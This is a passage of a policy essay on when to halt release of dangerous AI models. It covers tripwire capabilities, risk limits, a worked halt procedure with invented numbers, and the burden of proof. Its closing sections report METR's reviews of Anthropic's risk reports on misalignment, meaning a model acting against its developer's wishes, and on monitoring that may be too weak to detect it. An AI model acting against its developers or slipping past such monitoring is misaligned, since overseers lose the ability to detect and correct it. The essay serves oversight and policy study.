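Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions but not settle them. A company or regulator would choose a tolerable level of risk, work out roughly which abilities would exceed it, and then mostly act on tests of those abilities. That seems the right use of risk limits for now. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that a threshold defined only by a phrase like "meaningful uplift" identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. With a number, people at least have to explain why they put the threshold where they did.

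### Tripwires and warning signs

A trigger is easier to use than a probability, because officials can see whether it has happened. Panjabi gives an example from 2023, when he worked at the White House and learned that H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed to watch for sustained spread between people. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found nothing unusual, and waited.

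*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes several "tripwires", which are abilities that should trigger costly protections. If the protections aren't ready, development or release should be delayed. Four of the tripwires concern biological, chemical or cyber misuse. Panjabi's three signs, from October 2026, are all biological.

| Proposal | Sign | Paired action | What it observes |
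|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | AI gives a non-expert a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Reliable refusals; secure weights | What attackers could do |
| Karnofsky | AI lets several modest state programmes make such weapons as well as a top team could in 2023 | The same, strong enough to resist states | What attackers could do |
| Karnofsky | AI lifts a modest state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Compare its value for attack and defence before wide release; strong protections if needed | What attackers could do |
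| Karnofsky | AI dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Similar | What attackers could do |
| Panjabi | Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent testing before release | What attackers could do |
| Panjabi | Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools | What attackers are doing |
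| Panjabi | AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening at DNA companies, automated laboratories and DNA printers | What attackers could do |

None of the seven signs measures defences, so a model would trigger Karnofsky's tripwires at the same point however strong a country's defences were. He does acknowledge that the biological danger also depends on how well society controls things like synthetic DNA, and his response to the hacking tripwire includes asking how much the model helps defenders.

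Karnofsky chose threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. He thinks the case is weaker for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because NotPetya, one of the worst cyberattacks so far, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017. He also suggests pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. If a model passes it, no better evidence is available, so the developer should act as though the model may well have the dangerous ability.

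Two later projects came close to his limit evals. He wanted novices to attempt harmless versions of the hardest biology laboratory steps, with and without a model, which is roughly what Active Site did. He also suggested giving experienced researchers early access to a model to see whether they found many more software flaws. Project Glasswing did this on a very large scale, but without a control group. Based on these results, Claude Mythos Preview probably reached the tripwire for software flaws in April 2026, while the mid-2025 models did not visibly reach the one for biological novices.

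A practical weakness of Panjabi's signs is that some of the actions he pairs with them have to come first. Nobody can tell that a suspicious DNA order came from an AI model unless the model's output is already watermarked or traceable. Independent testers are the people most likely to notice a novice solving an expert's problem, so hiring them after it happens is too late. All the actions he proposes are worth taking now, but none is a halt, so anyone who accepts the threshold argument would have to add one.

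They would also need triggers based on measurements of defences. For example, inspectors could send disguised orders to a random sample of DNA companies and publish the share that shipped them, scan hospitals' networks for unpatched machines, or time how long health agencies take to notice a simulated outbreak. Restrictions could then tighten when defences are weak and loosen when they improve.

### Six steps, in order

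No published proposal covers every part of the threshold argument, so the sequence below combines the head start and defence time from earlier sections with Karnofsky's tests, Koessler and colleagues' risk limits, and Panjabi's practice of agreeing on actions in advance. The example uses invented numbers for a model that can break into water companies' control systems.

1. **Test uplift.** Compare people using the new model with similar people using the best tools they could already get. If the new model adds nothing, the assessment can end here. In the example, 60% of ordinary programmers break into a copy of a water company's network with the model, and 10% do so without it.

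2. **Estimate the head start.** Use the lag for this particular ability, and plan around the short end of the range. Assessors think attackers could download an equivalent model in four to eight months, so they use four.

3. **Audit the defence time.** Check a random sample of the organisations at risk, since their suppliers' promises may be optimistic. The audit finds that 40% of water companies will have secured their systems after four months, and 85% after eight.

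4. **Estimate residual risk.** Assessors expect 200 attempts in a year, half of which would succeed against an unprotected company, costing $20 million each. With nobody protected, the expected loss is $2 billion. With 60% of companies still exposed at month four, it is $1.2 billion. The government will tolerate $300 million, so at most 15% of companies can remain exposed. That makes the defence time eight months, and the defence is four months late.

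5. **Choose the narrowest adequate halt.** The water companies need the model to find their own weaknesses, so stopping the model entirely would make matters worse. The developer keeps its own model away from attackers for eight months, and the companies that publish open weights delay an equivalent model by four. If they refuse, the first developer's caution cannot close the gap, and the government should send repair crews instead.

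6. **Fix the conditions for ending it.** The halt ends when a fresh random sample finds no more than 15% of water companies exposed.

The steps are in this order because assessors use each result to decide what to measure next. They need to know which attack the model makes easier before they can audit the defences against it, and they need to estimate the residual risk before they can say how much defence is enough. This sometimes puts a slow step before a quicker one, since a good uplift trial can take months. In an emergency, assessors would have to do several steps at once and impose a short halt in the meantime.

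The same procedure would be harder to follow in biology, because so little is known about the head start that the range of answers at step four would be very wide. An honest assessor would report the range and say which assumptions put the result over the limit.

### When a halt should end

A halt should end when the reason for starting it no longer applies. In the water example, the halt began because too many companies were exposed, so it ends when enough of them are safe. It should not end because the developer has made its model better behaved, or be extended because officials have a different concern.

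A halt might also end because the danger turns out to be smaller than people feared. If a larger repeat of a laboratory trial showed that a model gave novices almost no help, there would be little reason left to withhold it from them. The halt may also have stopped working. Once attackers can download an equally capable model with no protections, keeping a well-guarded one from the public does little except deprive honest users of it.

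Some halts also need a review date, because defences may never be ready. Water companies might put off the repairs once a halt had made the problem less urgent, and the AI developer would then be waiting for people it doesn't control. At the review, whoever wants to continue the halt should have to show that the gap is closing. In the earlier notation, this means showing that k is still larger than c, so that each extra month delays attackers more than it delays defenders.

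If the review is inconclusive, what happens next should depend on whether the developer can undo the release. A company that reopens access to a model on its own servers can start with a few thousand users, watch for misuse and close access again, but nobody can recall open weights. A sensible default would be to let restrictions on hosted models lapse unless someone justifies them, and to keep restrictions on open weights until someone shows that lifting them is safe.

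Supporters of a halt should admit from the start that it may be permanent when the threat is something like mirror bacteria, for which waiting will not produce an adequate defence.

### Who should judge, and who should have to prove it

Koessler and colleagues think that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears it. But the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and weak points in society. Unless they share it, regulators would have to trust what companies say about their models, and companies would have to guess about the threats.

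The burden of proof can decide the outcome when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is. The Active Site trial, for example, neither showed an uplift nor ruled out a doubling of novices' chances. On this evidence, a developer required to prove that its model did not double a novice's chances would fail, and the model would stay off the market. If the government instead had to prove that the model helped novices, it would fail too, and the model would go on sale.

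American proposals differ on who should bear the burden. The approval required by Senator Schiff's bill would put most of it on the developer. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that a draft bill from Anthropic seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for officials who wanted to block a model. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

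A fair division of the burden of proof would depend on what each side is asking for. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer that wants to publish the weights of a model with plausible biological uplift should have to show that doing so is safe. A government that wants to stop all training for two years is asking everyone else to give up a great deal, and should have to show that a narrower halt would fail. Reasonable suspicion should be enough to justify a pause of a few weeks while testers finish their work.

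### False alarms and missed dangers

No trigger will be right every time. Suppose ten of the next 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine dangerous models and nine harmless ones, so half the alarms will be false, and it will miss one dangerous model.

It would be foolish either to ignore the alarms from such a test or to impose a long halt after every one, so the quick test should be used to decide which models need a slower, better test. Koessler and colleagues similarly suggest that exceeding a risk limit could require a company to run deeper evaluations or notify a regulator, without automatically stopping the model.

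How cautious to be depends on the cost of halting needlessly and the cost of failing to halt when the danger is real. If, for illustration, a halt costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm when the danger is real, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 2%. At that threshold, 49 needless halts for every disaster prevented would break even. People tend to find this hard to accept because the cost of a needless halt is more visible than a disaster that was prevented.

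But false alarms also do harm that the calculation leaves out. After several false alarms, companies may stop cooperating and the public may stop listening. Panjabi's trigger was useful partly because it stopped the White House from treating two infections in one family as a pandemic. Scientists who lose access to a model may also fail to develop a treatment that would have saved lives, and a cautious assessor should count those lives too.

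### Secrecy and conflicts of interest

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing the details of a successful biological test, or a list of unprotected water companies, would help attackers. AI companies also want to keep their methods from competitors, but that is a much weaker reason to withhold information about a danger from the public.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The reviewers could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Assessments of misuse should include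 such a table as a minimum, so that readers know how much they are taking on trust.

A developer that assesses its own model has an incentive to find it safe. Koessler and colleagues warn that numerical limits can make this worse, because a company that knows the limit also knows which estimate will allow it to release the model. One remedy they suggest is to divide the estimate among several assessors, so that none of them knows how their own answer affects the total. For example, one could estimate the chance that an attacker obtains a pathogen, and another the chance that the attacker can grow it.

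People outside the companies also vary in how independent they are. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Anyone can still judge his tripwires on their merits, but these ties would be a good reason not to let him decide whether Anthropic had crossed one.

### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a useful example of what outsiders can do. The review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes, rather than misuse by attackers, but checking a company's account of its own models is difficult in much the same ways for both.

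Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR changed some wording after hearing from the company, but did not change its conclusions.

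The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

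METR could check whether Anthropic's argument was coherent and could see some evidence that the public couldn't, but it could not independently confirm the facts in the report. An agreement that rests on a model's limited ability also goes out of date quickly, because the next model may be more capable.

METR's reviews of another section of Anthropic's risk reports, on automated AI research, show how much access matters. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in the February report because of other evidence, and would probably have disagreed on the company's evidence alone. Anthropic's models had done so well on most of the relevant tests that the results no longer settled the question. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR had much more private data for the August report.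 It agreed that the risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Access has since improved. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company computers and desks, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). According to the headline, Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

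Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not one, because it has too few people, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants, and the two organisations are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them, and an accountant with similar ties might have to give up an audit.

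Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything. But METR has publicly contradicted parts of the company's case in its reviews, which a captive reviewer would have been unlikely to do. METR is better seen as a useful source of evidence for a regulator that can stop a model.

Reviewers embedded at Anthropic would also see only part of the evidence the threshold argument requires. They could check the uplift tests, the misuse filters and the security of the weights, but not how many DNA companies would ship a disguised order or how many hospitals had installed last month's patches. Another team would need the authority to inspect those organisations, and someone would have to combine the two sets of findings before the head start ran out.
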